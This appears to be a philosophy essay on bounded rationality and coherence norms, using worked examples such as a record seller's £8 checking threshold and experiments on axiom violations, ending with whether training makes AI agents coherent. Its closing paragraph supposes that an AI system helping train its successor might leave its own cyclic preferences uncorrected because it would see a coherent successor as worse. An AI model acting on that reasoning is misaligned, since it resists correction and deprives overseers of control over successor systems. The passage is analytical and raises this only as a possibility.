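The foraging rule that keeps an animal alive through the winter also makes it choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. We could judge the rule instead of these choices, by comparing it with other rules the animal might have followed and asking which would serve the animal best. We can make this comparison even when a rule's outputs conflict, so we can use it to judge an incoherent process.

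### From appropriate deliberation to the best program

Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", a definition Thorstad discusses in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022). Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, which means setting minimum standards and taking the first option that meets them. Thorstad's example is someone booking a hotel room for a conference, who looks at rooms one at a time and takes the first that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This saves a lot of comparing, but Simon's definition leaves open what makes this procedure appropriate.

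The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more exact standard in 1971. An agent with "type I" rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking used no time or other resources. An agent with "type II" rationality also takes those resources into account. A type II chess player with a minute to move would examine whichever lines of play lead to the best choice within the minute. But Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that working out which lines to examine can take longer than examining them, so a player who had to do both could run out of time.

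Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs. A program fixes what an agent will do in every situation, including how long it will think. Let M be a machine and l a program that it can run. The designer doesn't know exactly which environment E the machine will face, but gives each a probability p(E). If U(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E, the value of the program is

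V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(l, M, E)

and the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M)

where argmax picks out the program with the highest value among those M can run. An agent that runs l* is bounded-optimal.

The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long will lose on time, so its value is low. Some program must also meet the standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score against a given set of opponents, even if nobody knows which.

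The formula doesn't require coherent outputs. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose a quick reading takes 1 second and is right 70 per cent of the time, while a careful one takes 6 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the 10 seconds after the current one. A machine that only reads quickly sorts 63 per cent of letters correctly, and one that only reads carefully sorts 38 per cent. A machine that reads quickly, then carefully, and uses the best reading it has finished when the next letter arrives sorts 70.5 per cent correctly. The best of these programs therefore makes the machine a mixed-process agent, which may send the same letter to Leeds or to London depending on when the next one arrives.

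If the machine had the next letter's arrival time in advance, it would need only the most accurate reading it could finish by then.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. For a single decision, the best heuristic for a given brain is

h* = argmax [expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort]

where the choice is among heuristics that the brain can carry out. Researchers start by describing the problem a person has to solve and guessing which mental operations are available and what each costs. They derive the best heuristic, compare it with what people do, and revise their guesses if the two don't match. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, although they did what the best strategy recommended only about 55 per cent of the time.

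Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already, and left us with simple rules that work well enough. They don't think people solve it before they decide.

### When the stakes exceed 8

Suppose that Nadia sells second-hand records. An album exists in two pressings, one with a red label and one with a blue label, and collectors want whichever came first. Over all the albums she handles, Nadia can tell the first pressing at a glance 70 per cent of the time. If she works out the dates from the serial numbers, she is right 95 per cent of the time, but this takes time worth £2 to her. Let the stakes S be how much more the first pressing is worth than the other. If a right answer earns her S and a wrong one earns nothing, her average gains are

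glance: 0.70 · S

serial numbers: 0.95 · S − 2

Working it out is worthwhile only if 0.25 · S is more than 2, which means the stakes must exceed £8. Nadia's policy is to glance when the stakes are £8 or less and to work it out when they are higher.

For one album, the first pressing is worth £7 more if both copies are worn and £9 more if both are clean. With worn copies, glancing at the labels earns £4.90 on average and checking the serial numbers earns £4.65. With clean copies, the figures are £6.30 and £6.55. Suppose the red label came first but the blue one looks older. Nadia will then choose the blue label if the copies are worn and, assuming she reads the serial numbers correctly, the red label if they are clean. No single credence about which label came first explains both choices. She can see the serial numbers in both cases, so she has no more evidence when the copies are clean, but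 she makes more use of it. Even so, her policy of glancing at worn copies and checking the serial numbers of clean ones earns more than always using either method.

A trader who knows her policy can exploit it. He brings in worn copies with blue labels and swaps them for her worn copies with red labels, one at a time. Each swap costs her £7, which is never enough to make her work out the dates. After ten swaps, he offers to return all ten red-label copies for the ten blue-label ones and £60. Because £70 is now at stake, she works out the dates, sees that the red-label copies are worth £70 more, and accepts. She has her own records back and is £60 poorer, not counting her time. She would have turned down the ten swaps if he had proposed them as one deal.

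Her £8 threshold assumed that each question comes up once, but the trader asked the same one ten times. Answering at a glance earns her £49 on average over ten records, while working out the answer once and remembering it earns £64.50. The threshold also assumed that nobody chooses albums to fool her. Out of 100 albums, she misjudges 30 at a glance and about 5 by the serial numbers. Even if those 5 are all among the 30, the serial numbers give her the right answer for the other 25. If the trader brings only albums that she misjudges at a glance, working out the answer pays whenever the stakes exceed £2.40.

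Nadia can limit the damage by keeping a running total of the stakes for each album and working out the dates once the total exceeds £8. She loses £7 on the first swap. The second would bring the total to £14, so she spends £2 worth of time working out the dates and refuses, which brings her loss to £9. If the serial numbers mislead her about one in six of the albums that fool her glance, her average loss over ten offers is £19.50, still far below £70.

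The trader could respond by offering ten different albums, so that no album's total passes £7. If she kept a single running total for all his offers, she would work out every second one. Working out an ordinary £7 offer costs her only 25p more on average than glancing, and it saves her at least £3.83 against a trader who brings only albums that fool her glance. If more than about one in sixteen of her £7 offers come from such traders, she does best to work them all out.

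People also seem to think harder when more is at stake. When one option pays off 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, people often choose the first only about 70 per cent of the time, although they would win more by always choosing it. They would behave this way if they imagined one outcome before each choice and acted on it. According to Lieder and Griffiths, Vul and colleagues calculated that a single imagined outcome is enough when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, but that higher stakes justify imagining more. In other experiments, people gradually moved towards always choosing the better option as the money increased.

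### When two processes are best

Nadia needs two processes because the stakes vary from record to record. If every record had the same stakes, she could always use the better process. But it isn't obvious that she should use only two.

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, studied how many processes a bounded-optimal agent should have. An agent with many can match its effort closely to each problem, but has to spend more effort choosing among them. They analysed a single choice between two options and planning in a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent takes a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. In both cases, the best number of processes depended on how much the environment varied and how much effort it took to choose among them. When the best number was two, one process was fast and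 error-prone and the other slow and accurate.

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, extend this to explain why people might have two systems instead of one or many. They find a plausible range of conditions in which the best combination is one system that doesn't deliberate at all and another that deliberates and is more accurate.

Nadia's shop can show how this happens. Give her a third process, checking a record against photographs on her phone, which is right 85 per cent of the time and costs 80p. Suppose that a third of her records have stakes of £2, a third £8 and a third £20. Her average gains, before counting the effort of choosing a process, are:

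| Processes she can use | At £2 | At £8 | At £20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | £1.40 | £5.60 | £14.00 | £7.00 |
| Photographs | £0.90 | £6.00 | £16.20 | £7.70 |
| Serial numbers | −£0.10 | £5.60 | £17.00 | £7.50 |
| Glance and serial numbers | £1.40 | £5.60 | £17.00 | £8.00 |
| All three | £1.40 | £6.00 | £17.00 | £8.13 |

If Nadia could use only one process, she should check the photographs. If she could use two, she should combine the fastest with the most accurate and leave out the photographs. Going from the best single process to the best pair adds 30p to her average, and using all three adds another 13p. If choosing among processes costs her 20p for each one beyond the first, she should use two. If it costs 10p she should use all three, and if it costs 40p she should use only the photographs.

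These results make it less surprising that people have both fast and deliberate processes, but they don't show that people combine them in the best way. The best way depends on how much time and effort each process takes and which problems people face.

### Success in an environment

A strategy is ecologically rational to the extent that it succeeds in the environment where it is used. This standard also grew out of Simon's work, and its best-known defender is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. For example, the rule "take the best" can be used to guess which of two cities is larger from the first clue that separates them. The rule counts as rational where it picks the larger city often enough and with little enough effort, whether or not its judgements are consistent.

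Bounded optimality also depends on the environment, through p(E), but it requires the best program that a particular machine can run. We can show that a strategy is ecologically rational by comparing it with a few rivals, without describing the machine or searching through all its programs. We also don't have to assume that a simple rule gives up accuracy to save effort. Thorstad notes that simple rules sometimes reliably outperform complicated ones, even before we count the effort saved. One reason is that a complicated rule based on few examples can fit accidental patterns that don't recur.

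By both standards, whether a policy is good can depend on the environment. Nadia's £8 threshold works well with ordinary customers but badly with the trader, so we have to decide which environment counts. An experimenter can make a good rule look bad by creating a situation people rarely meet, while a defender of the rule can always look for another environment where it would have worked. Lieder and Griffiths would average over all the environments that fit the information the agent has had, perhaps including environments its ancestors lived in.

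### Whose utility?

Bounded optimality doesn't require an agent to maximise expected utility on each occasion, but it ranks programs by V(l, M), the expected utility of running program l on machine M. This ranking can't contain a cycle, even though the agent's own choices may. Anyone who rejects the independence axiom because of Allais's example can also object to this ranking, since it averages over environments in the way that independence supports.

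Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. This is reasonable for a mail sorter, because the post office decides what counts as a success, and for Nadia, because both of her processes aim at the same money. It is harder to apply to Ana, who picks salad when she has time and chips when people are waiting behind her. If she wants salad every day, her habit saves a moment's thought but gets her the wrong lunch. If she wants chips whenever she is hurried, it saves the thought and gets her the right one. We can't score her policy until we know which is true, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer this from her behaviour alone.

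Evolution is no substitute for a designer here. A rule could help someone leave more descendants without helping them get anything they want.

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why anyone ought to be resource-rational. One answer would adapt the usual arguments for expected utility, such as representation theorems and Dutch books, but he thinks it isn't obvious that these carry over. Another would appeal to survival and reproduction. Researchers would then have to show that people who use the recommended strategies survive and reproduce better, and that the strategies have some other merit, such as accuracy or making people happier. Repeating the original cost-benefit calculation wouldn't be enough.

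Lieder and Griffiths present their method mainly as a way to build models of the mind, though they also call resource rationality a more realistic standard for judging people.

### Explaining too much

Critics also worry that we can use the method to excuse any behaviour. If Nadia goes by a glance even when the stakes are £20, we can still call her policy optimal by supposing that working out serial numbers costs her more than £5. This resembles the triviality objection to the expected-utility axioms, except that we invent costs instead of utilities.

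Bates, Sims and Jacobs also raise this objection in another commentary on the Lieder and Griffiths article. Researchers explain decisions by limited time, memory by limited storage, and conversation by the effort of speaking. If they can choose a new limit for each subject, they risk producing "just-so" stories that fit the data but explain little. Bates and colleagues would use the same limit for every subject, the amount of information a system can carry.

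Lieder and Griffiths accept that careless assumptions about costs could make real irrationality look sensible. They reply that limits are properties of the brain, so researchers can measure them separately. For example, we could time Nadia with the serial numbers and find out what she would otherwise earn in those minutes. When nobody has measured a cost, they think researchers should test the model on behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. That is a good answer in principle, but they admit that such measurements are still difficult and that this can make their models hard to refute in practice.

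It may also be unclear which limits to treat as fixed. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, point out that cognitive scientists don't agree on what the limits of human thought are. Billions of neurons work in parallel in the brain, yet people can't follow two conversations at once. Some limits also change with practice. If Nadia practised until reading serial numbers cost her only £1, her threshold would fall from £8 to £4. Her present policy may be the best for her present skills, but she would still do better in the long run by practising. Musslick and Masís suggest that agents take such gains into account when deciding how to use their time.

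### Deciding how to decide

Any standard that counts the time and effort spent deciding seems to lead to a regress. Thorstad illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick a sum right away, or first think about it in one of several ways. But then they also have to choose a way of thinking, and a way of making that choice, and so on. If they must decide how to make each choice before making it, they will never decide how much to save.

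Some economists have tried to solve all the levels at once, by proving that the series of problems reaches a limit. Thorstad objects that a limit of infinitely many problems has little to do with anything a limited agent faces. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed instead that the agent stop at some level and settle for a satisfactory choice. Thorstad agrees that agents should stop, but doesn't see how they could use satisficing to decide where. A satisficer still has to set minimum standards and choose an order for looking at the options, and could deliberate about both.

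Thorstad himself thinks the agent faces several separate problems, such as how much to save and how long to think about it, each with its own answer. An agent faces only the problems in which it has real options, and for people these are probably just the first few levels. The best answer at a higher level may be not to deliberate at all. People also don't need a theory of their own minds to choose how to think, because they can respond to feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

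Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress differently, since a program can be the best one for a machine without the machine having to work that out. But their standard then gives the agent little guidance. A designer might use it to choose a program, but Nadia can't search through every policy her brain could run.

Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and that the results won't be perfectly resource-rational. Colombo replies that, if so, falling short of that standard can't by itself count as an error. We would first need to know how close to the standard a limited agent has to come.

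### Good policies and bad acts

In Thorstad's example, a sensible policy leads a hotel guest to act foolishly. She turns down a $100 room that beats most of her standards and comes with an excellent rewards programme, because it is six miles away instead of five. She ends up with a barely acceptable room for almost $150. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberating isn't worth the effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad thinks this sounds too much like a paradox to accept as it stands.

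Many followers of Simon remove the paradox by counting an act as rational whenever it comes from a rational procedure. Thorstad's objection uses the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People who say that the ball costs 10 cents often show signs of sensing that they might be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a good policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. If this answer is one of them, Simon's followers would have to say that there is nothing wrong with believing it. But the belief is plainly mistaken, and so was the way the person reached it.

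Another solution is to lower the standard for acts, so that any satisfactory act is rational. The philosopher Michael Slote defended this with the example of someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price, though they could get more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad replies that the seller has turned down free money, which they could at least have given to charity. Lowering the standard also makes it hard to explain why people often take back their answers when someone points out a mistake.

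Thorstad prefers to judge the act and the procedure separately, each by whether it is the best available. Booking the room is rational only if no other room has higher expected utility. Satisficing is rational only if no other way of choosing has higher expected utility, counting the effort of choosing. The guest can therefore use the best procedure and still book the wrong room. Thorstad thinks we should usually give at least as much weight to the procedure as to the act. In his example, urgent problems at work and at home take up all of a mother's attention, and as a result she takes out a loan she can't repay. The loan was a mistake, but she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could.

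Thorstad leaves open how this view fits with coherence norms. The natural extension is to apply the norms to preferences and beliefs, and judge policies by how well they serve the agent. Nadia then violates a norm when she treats the blue label as the first pressing if a copy is worn and the red label as the first if it is clean, even though her policy may be the best she can follow. This seems better than calling her choices coherent because the policy is good, or calling the policy bad because her choices conflict.

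It also explains what she should do if a customer tells her for free what the serial numbers mean. The £2 cost that justified going by a glance no longer applies, so she has no reason to stand by her first answer.

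## Whether deliberation has authority over fast responses

Nadia should give up her first answer when a customer explains the serial numbers, because they are a more reliable guide to which record is worth more. But if Ana wants salad when she has time to think and chips when she is hurried, neither process is a more reliable guide to the same thing. Many economists would still take her deliberate choice of salad as her real preference and treat her hurried choices as noise or error. On that view, coherence norms apply only to the deliberate process, so Ana violates none of them by grabbing the chips.

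The usual argument for this proposal goes as follows:

1. The more people deliberate, the better their choices fit the axioms.
2. When people think about the axioms, they want their choices to satisfy them.
3. So a choice that violates an axiom is a mistake by the chooser's own standard, and deliberation is the way to correct it.

### Savage's correction

The model for this argument is an exchange between Leonard Savage and Allais in May 1952, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examine in detail in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage was presenting his axioms at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch, Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two pairs, and Savage's choices violated one of those axioms, a close relative of independence.

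Savage later looked at the gambles in a different way. In the version with 100 tickets, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option he picks, so he can ignore them. The remaining tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, so anyone who prefers the safer option in one pair has a reason to prefer it in the other. This led him to reverse one of his choices, and he wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to what he had chosen at lunch.

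### Do people want to satisfy the axioms?

The inventor of a set of axioms is not a typical judge of them. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave Allais's problem to 29 people, showed them arguments against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the axiom. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that violations also persisted in later experiments with real payments.

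Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked people about the axioms before they had made any choices. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six axioms written as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. Under the transitivity rule, for example, anyone who picked black over grey and grey over white would automatically get black over white. Participants could let the experimenters apply the rule or choose for themselves, and about 85 per cent accepted each rule. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give white over black in the same case. Only about 10 per cent accepted those.

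The participants then chose among gambles likely to make them violate the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to obey it. They violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't accepted it. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the axiom, or leave both alone.

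| Rule they had accepted and violated | Changed their gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed their gambles but were still inconsistent, or changed both the gambles and the rule. The polite guest violated the condition called contraction consistency by declining the last apple. Dominance requires people to choose one gamble over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money and a better chance of reaching some.

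Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes in Savage's sense. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the axiom. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, and those are hard to interpret. Some participants were probably tired. In a version where refusing a rule cost $1, people left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices under an axiom, and 65 per cent the last time.

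Some people will also bring their choices into line with any rule on the screen, however silly, so the important comparison is between each axiom and its opposite. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data in this way. People corrected significantly more violations of the axiom than of its opposite only for transitivity and contraction consistency. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on contraction consistency with 451 people. Those who had accepted the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference is clear, but most of the violations remained. (About half the participants accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood it.)

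Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes, but the data are too limited to show this for all four. One axiom requires people to choose the same way whenever the same choice comes up. People changed their gambles in 79 per cent of conflicts with this axiom, but so few had accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts with it for comparison. People who left their violations of independence unchanged may have rejected the axiom, or may not have understood how a rule about mixtures of gambles applied to their choices.

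Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposites had made the axioms look better than they would alone. They left the opposites out and showed 237 people gambles in a format that made the reasons for violating an axiom easier to see. Here is one pair:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first has a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second 38 per cent, so the first dominates. But one time in five, a person who picks the first will get nothing when the second would have paid €30, and may want to avoid that regret.

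Acceptance of the axioms now ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence, the part of independence that Allais's problem tests. Everyone, including people who had rejected the axioms, then reviewed all their choices. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the axiom, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting it and still violating it. About a quarter of the 948 results, one for each pairing of person and axiom, fitted either description, and 70 per cent of those were intentional violations. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations for dominance, but much rarer for the other axioms, including transitivity.

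This method may overstate how many people reject the axioms on principle. It counts people as having violated a rule on purpose if they turned the rule down at the start, violated it, and then clicked through the review without changing anything. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because they offered revisions only to people who had accepted the rule.

How researchers present a conflict also seems to matter. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) call people's first answers "untutored" and let them reconsider any that clash with the axioms. Herweg and colleagues report that people who saw their answers to two versions of a problem side by side moved, on average, towards the independence axiom. But the same person may accept a rule stated on its own and reject it after seeing the regret that violating it would spare them. If so, they had no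 settled standard before the experiment that made their first choice a mistake.

### Do slower choices fit the axioms better?

If deliberation brings people closer to the axioms, they should become more coherent as they think more about the same choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 choices among gambles five times, without feedback or arguments. Participants could decline to choose, but they lost 50 pence or cents if that choice determined their payment. Nobody could leave in the first hour, so participants had little reason to rush.

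| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Violated contraction consistency | 62% | 33% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Declined at least one choice | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

People became more coherent without help, which supports the first premise. But a third of them still violated contraction consistency in the last round, and the fall in violations of independence could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Violations of completeness did not fall. Twenty people declined to make the same difficult choice between two gambles with awkward probabilities all five times they saw it.

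The last round was also the fastest. Perhaps people worked out what they wanted in the early rounds and later remembered the answer. Deliberation would then partly explain the coherence, but the coherent choices would themselves be fast responses, so it would be odd to dismiss fast responses as noise. Or people may have settled on a simple rule, such as avoiding gambles with a high chance of paying nothing, which would make their choices more consistent whether or not the rule captured everything they cared about.

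Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated their experiment online with 500 people, testing only the independence axiom, and got a more awkward result. They included questions like the bat-and-ball problem, which test whether people check their first answer. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. People who dropped the axiom also took longer before their first click, averaging 41 seconds against 28 for those who changed their gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations, and slow participants may have been confused. Still, if deliberation reliably led people to accept independence, we would expect the slower and more reflective people to keep the axiom more often.

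Making deliberation harder doesn't always reduce coherence either. In 2020 the economists Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga reported an experiment in which people had to remember a number while dividing a budget between two accounts, a task much like the one in the Dutch study of household wealth. Remembering the number made people worse at reasoning problems but had no detectable effect on how consistently they divided the money.

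Time pressure can bring out old habits, as it did when volunteers had to respond to the coloured buildings in half a second or less. But an outdated habit can still be coherent. Omar's choices, for example, would be coherent if he always went by the photographs.

### First answers that are already right

The proposal also assumes that people who end up with the right answer got there by deliberating. De Neys argues that this is often false. In experiments he and others have run, people first answer a problem under time pressure while holding a pattern in memory, which leaves them little chance to deliberate. They then answer again with as much time as they like. People who are right the second time were usually right the first time too. Those who start with the wrong answer mostly keep it, and may spend the extra time finding reasons for it.

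These problems have correct answers that people can learn, so a quick correct answer may come from years of practice, some of it deliberate. A defender of deliberation could say that it trained the fast process and keeps authority over it, as a teacher does over a pupil. But a former pupil can become better than the teacher at what they were taught. De Neys's results also provide little direct evidence about preferences, because there is no answer key for whether Ana should want salad.

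The philosopher Peter Railton defends fast responses more broadly. He argues that feelings and intuitions come from a system that learns by comparing what a person expected with what happened. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before noticing a particular symptom. If the unease comes from many earlier cases, the nurse is responding to a real reason for concern, even without yet being able to say what it is. Railton adds that deliberation can't be the source of all responsiveness to reasons, because we would then face a regress, like having to decide how to decide, and could never begin.

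This defence covers only intuitions that have had the right training. Nadia's glance improves if collectors tell her when she has picked the wrong label. Omar's response to photographs could improve in the same way if he noticed afterwards which hotels he had enjoyed, but not if he had learned it from advertisements. Railton's argument shows that a fast response can be a source of good reasons, so we can't dismiss it for being fast. But good training doesn't guarantee that the agent is coherent, because even a well-trained process can conflict with another one.

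### The agent inside the shell

The idea that violations are mistakes has influenced policy proposals. *Nudge*, by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, recommends policies that steer people towards better choices "as judged by themselves". For instance, an employer might put the salad at the front of Ana's canteen, assuming that she would choose it if she had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists who take this approach try to reconstruct a person's latent preferences, meaning those that would remain after removing the effects of error.

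In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and the shell distorts them on the way out. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence about attention, habit and temptation, but none of it shows that a coherent set of preferences lies underneath. (The planner in Shefrin and Thaler's model has a coherent aim because the economists gave it one.)

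Suppose Ana had everything on Thaler and Sunstein's list, so that she knew all about both lunches, paid full attention, reasoned perfectly and had no trouble resisting temptation. She might still feel more like chips when the canteen is noisy and more like salad when it is quiet. Having everything on the list doesn't guarantee that her preferences will be the same in both settings, and it gives her no way to decide which feeling to act on. If we insist that a perfectly rational Ana would have only one preference, we assume what the argument was meant to prove.

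Dietrich and colleagues add that advocates of the approach rarely describe the reasoning that is supposed to correct the errors. The advocates say that slow thinking monitors and overrides fast thinking, but not how it turns incoherent preferences into coherent ones. A cycle like Omar's also doesn't show which choice was the mistake, so an economist who wants to correct it needs evidence that something went wrong in forming a particular preference.

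In his 2013 book on rationality and reasoning, the philosopher John Broome doubts that people who know what rationality requires can reason their way to satisfying it, as many writers seem to assume. Suppose Omar learns that his preferences among the hotels ought to be transitive. He can infer that he should give up at least one of them, but this conclusion is a belief about his preferences, and believing it doesn't remove any of them. Reasoning from the preferences themselves doesn't help either. Because he prefers A to B and B to C, he can come to prefer A to C. But he already prefers C to A, so he now has a contradictory pair as well as a cycle.

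Savage seems to be a counterexample, since he reasoned his way to satisfying his axiom. Dietrich and colleagues agree, and think Broome's objection doesn't apply because Savage's reasoning doesn't start from a claim about what rationality requires. He thought about the tickets and the money rather than his axioms, and formed a new preference between the gambles. They take this as an example of how someone can come to satisfy the axioms by reasoning, and of how a decision theorist might persuade others to do so.

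But they deny that it helps economists who want to correct other people's errors. Savage called his first choice an error after he looked at the gambles in a new way, and nobody had identified a fault in the thinking that produced it. Someone else could look at the same gambles and decide that certainty matters to them in its own right, because they would hate to win nothing after turning down a sure $2,400. That person would also have deliberated, and would keep the choices that Savage gave up.

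### What deliberation can still decide

Defenders of latent preferences can reply that some errors are easy to identify without assuming an inner agent. If Ana grabs the chips because she misread the sign for the salad, she was mistaken about what was on offer and would say so. Nadia's glance is wrong whenever it picks the less valuable record. In these cases the fast process fails at something the person was trying to do, and we can show this without mentioning the axioms. This is a good reply, but it bases authority on accuracy, so deliberation has authority over the glance only when it is more accurate, which it won't be if the glance is better trained.

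The economist Itzhak Gilboa offers a different defence, which leaves the verdict to each person. He calls behaviour rational for someone if they don't want to change it after seeing it analysed. By this test, the people who changed their gambles to fit an axiom had been irrational by their own standards, and those who understood the axiom and kept violating it had not. The test doesn't require a hidden set of coherent preferences, but accepting it means giving up the claim that incoherence is always a mistake. People's verdicts may also depend on how the experimenter presents the analysis, so the same person could pass on one day and fail on another.

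Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, likewise classifies inconsistent behaviour by whether people identify with the preferences behind it. People may identify with a fast response and reject a deliberate one, or the reverse. Ana may be glad that she reaches for chips on a bad day, and think she tells herself to eat salad at lunch only out of habit from a diet she no longer believes in. Or she may regret eating the chips. We couldn't tell which was true just from knowing that one response was fast and the other slow.

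Deliberation is unavoidable in one sense, because anyone who asks which of their two responses to trust is already deliberating, and they can't settle the question by habit. But people who deliberate needn't always side with the conclusions they reached by deliberating earlier. Omar might think it over and decide that the photographs show him something his list of facts leaves out, such as whether a room would cheer him up. He might then adopt the ranking A, B, C as his considered view. That would give him a reason to correct the response he had reached by thinking, which was to choose C over A.

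## Whether training makes artificial agents coherent

Omar has to correct his own responses, if he corrects them at all. When an artificial agent is trained, engineers do most of the correcting and keep the versions that work best. Some writers on AI predict that this will make capable agents coherent, however they work internally. An agent might combine quick responses with slow reasoning, as Omar does, but its choices would look like those of a single expected-utility maximiser.

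### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched an argument for this prediction in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, later developed it. Bales reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four expected-utility axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Highly capable agents won't accept such trades.
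3. So highly capable agents will satisfy the axioms and, by the representation theorem, will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

The reason to believe the second step is that an agent that accepts such trades is worse at its job, and people work hard to make these agents good at their jobs. Engineers improve them, companies drop the weaker ones, and AI systems help, for example by producing training data. In early versions of the argument, the agent itself would rewrite its code to stop the losses.

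None of this depends on how the agent decides. If a booking program chose hotels as Omar does, training could end its cycle by making it always use the same one of his two processes, no matter which.

The first step is doubtful, since nobody has found a true money pump against violations of continuity, and Thornley disputes the money pump for completeness. We also can't predict anything from the conclusion until we limit the utility functions an agent might have. Bales thinks the second step would fail even if we fixed both problems.

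### What immunity is worth

Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences that others could exploit. We might expect fierce competition between companies to have removed such ways of making decisions. Democracies also compete with other states, and one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Boards and democracies survive anyway, so either exploitation is rare or voting has advantages that outweigh it. Bales offers this only as a suggestive comparison. Voting also serves purposes that a software agent may not have, such as sharing power among people who disagree.

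An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that nobody offers. To exploit an agent's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, a trader would have to know about them, want to exploit them, and have some of the mineral. Chance might also present the losing trades in the right order, but an agent can protect itself against common accidents without being fully coherent. And although an agent that satisfies every axiom can't be money-pumped, it can still lose to fraudsters who lie, investors who know more than it does, and governments that make threats.

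Software may be easier to exploit than a board of directors. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of an agent's source code. Anyone can also find out with little effort what a public chatbot will accept, by putting the same offer to it thousands of times in different words.

Making an agent coherent also takes time and computation. Engineers who remove cycles from an agent's preferences could instead spend that time teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money. Computing expected utilities also becomes impractical when the agent distinguishes enough possible outcomes. An agent that only behaves as if it had computed them must still solve the same problem somehow. It can simplify the problem by grouping outcomes together, which loses detail, or by approximating, which leaves it only roughly coherent.

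An AI system that helps to train its successor may have a further reason to leave cyclic preferences uncorrected. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A coherent successor can't have all three preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The older system prefers C, so it will regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

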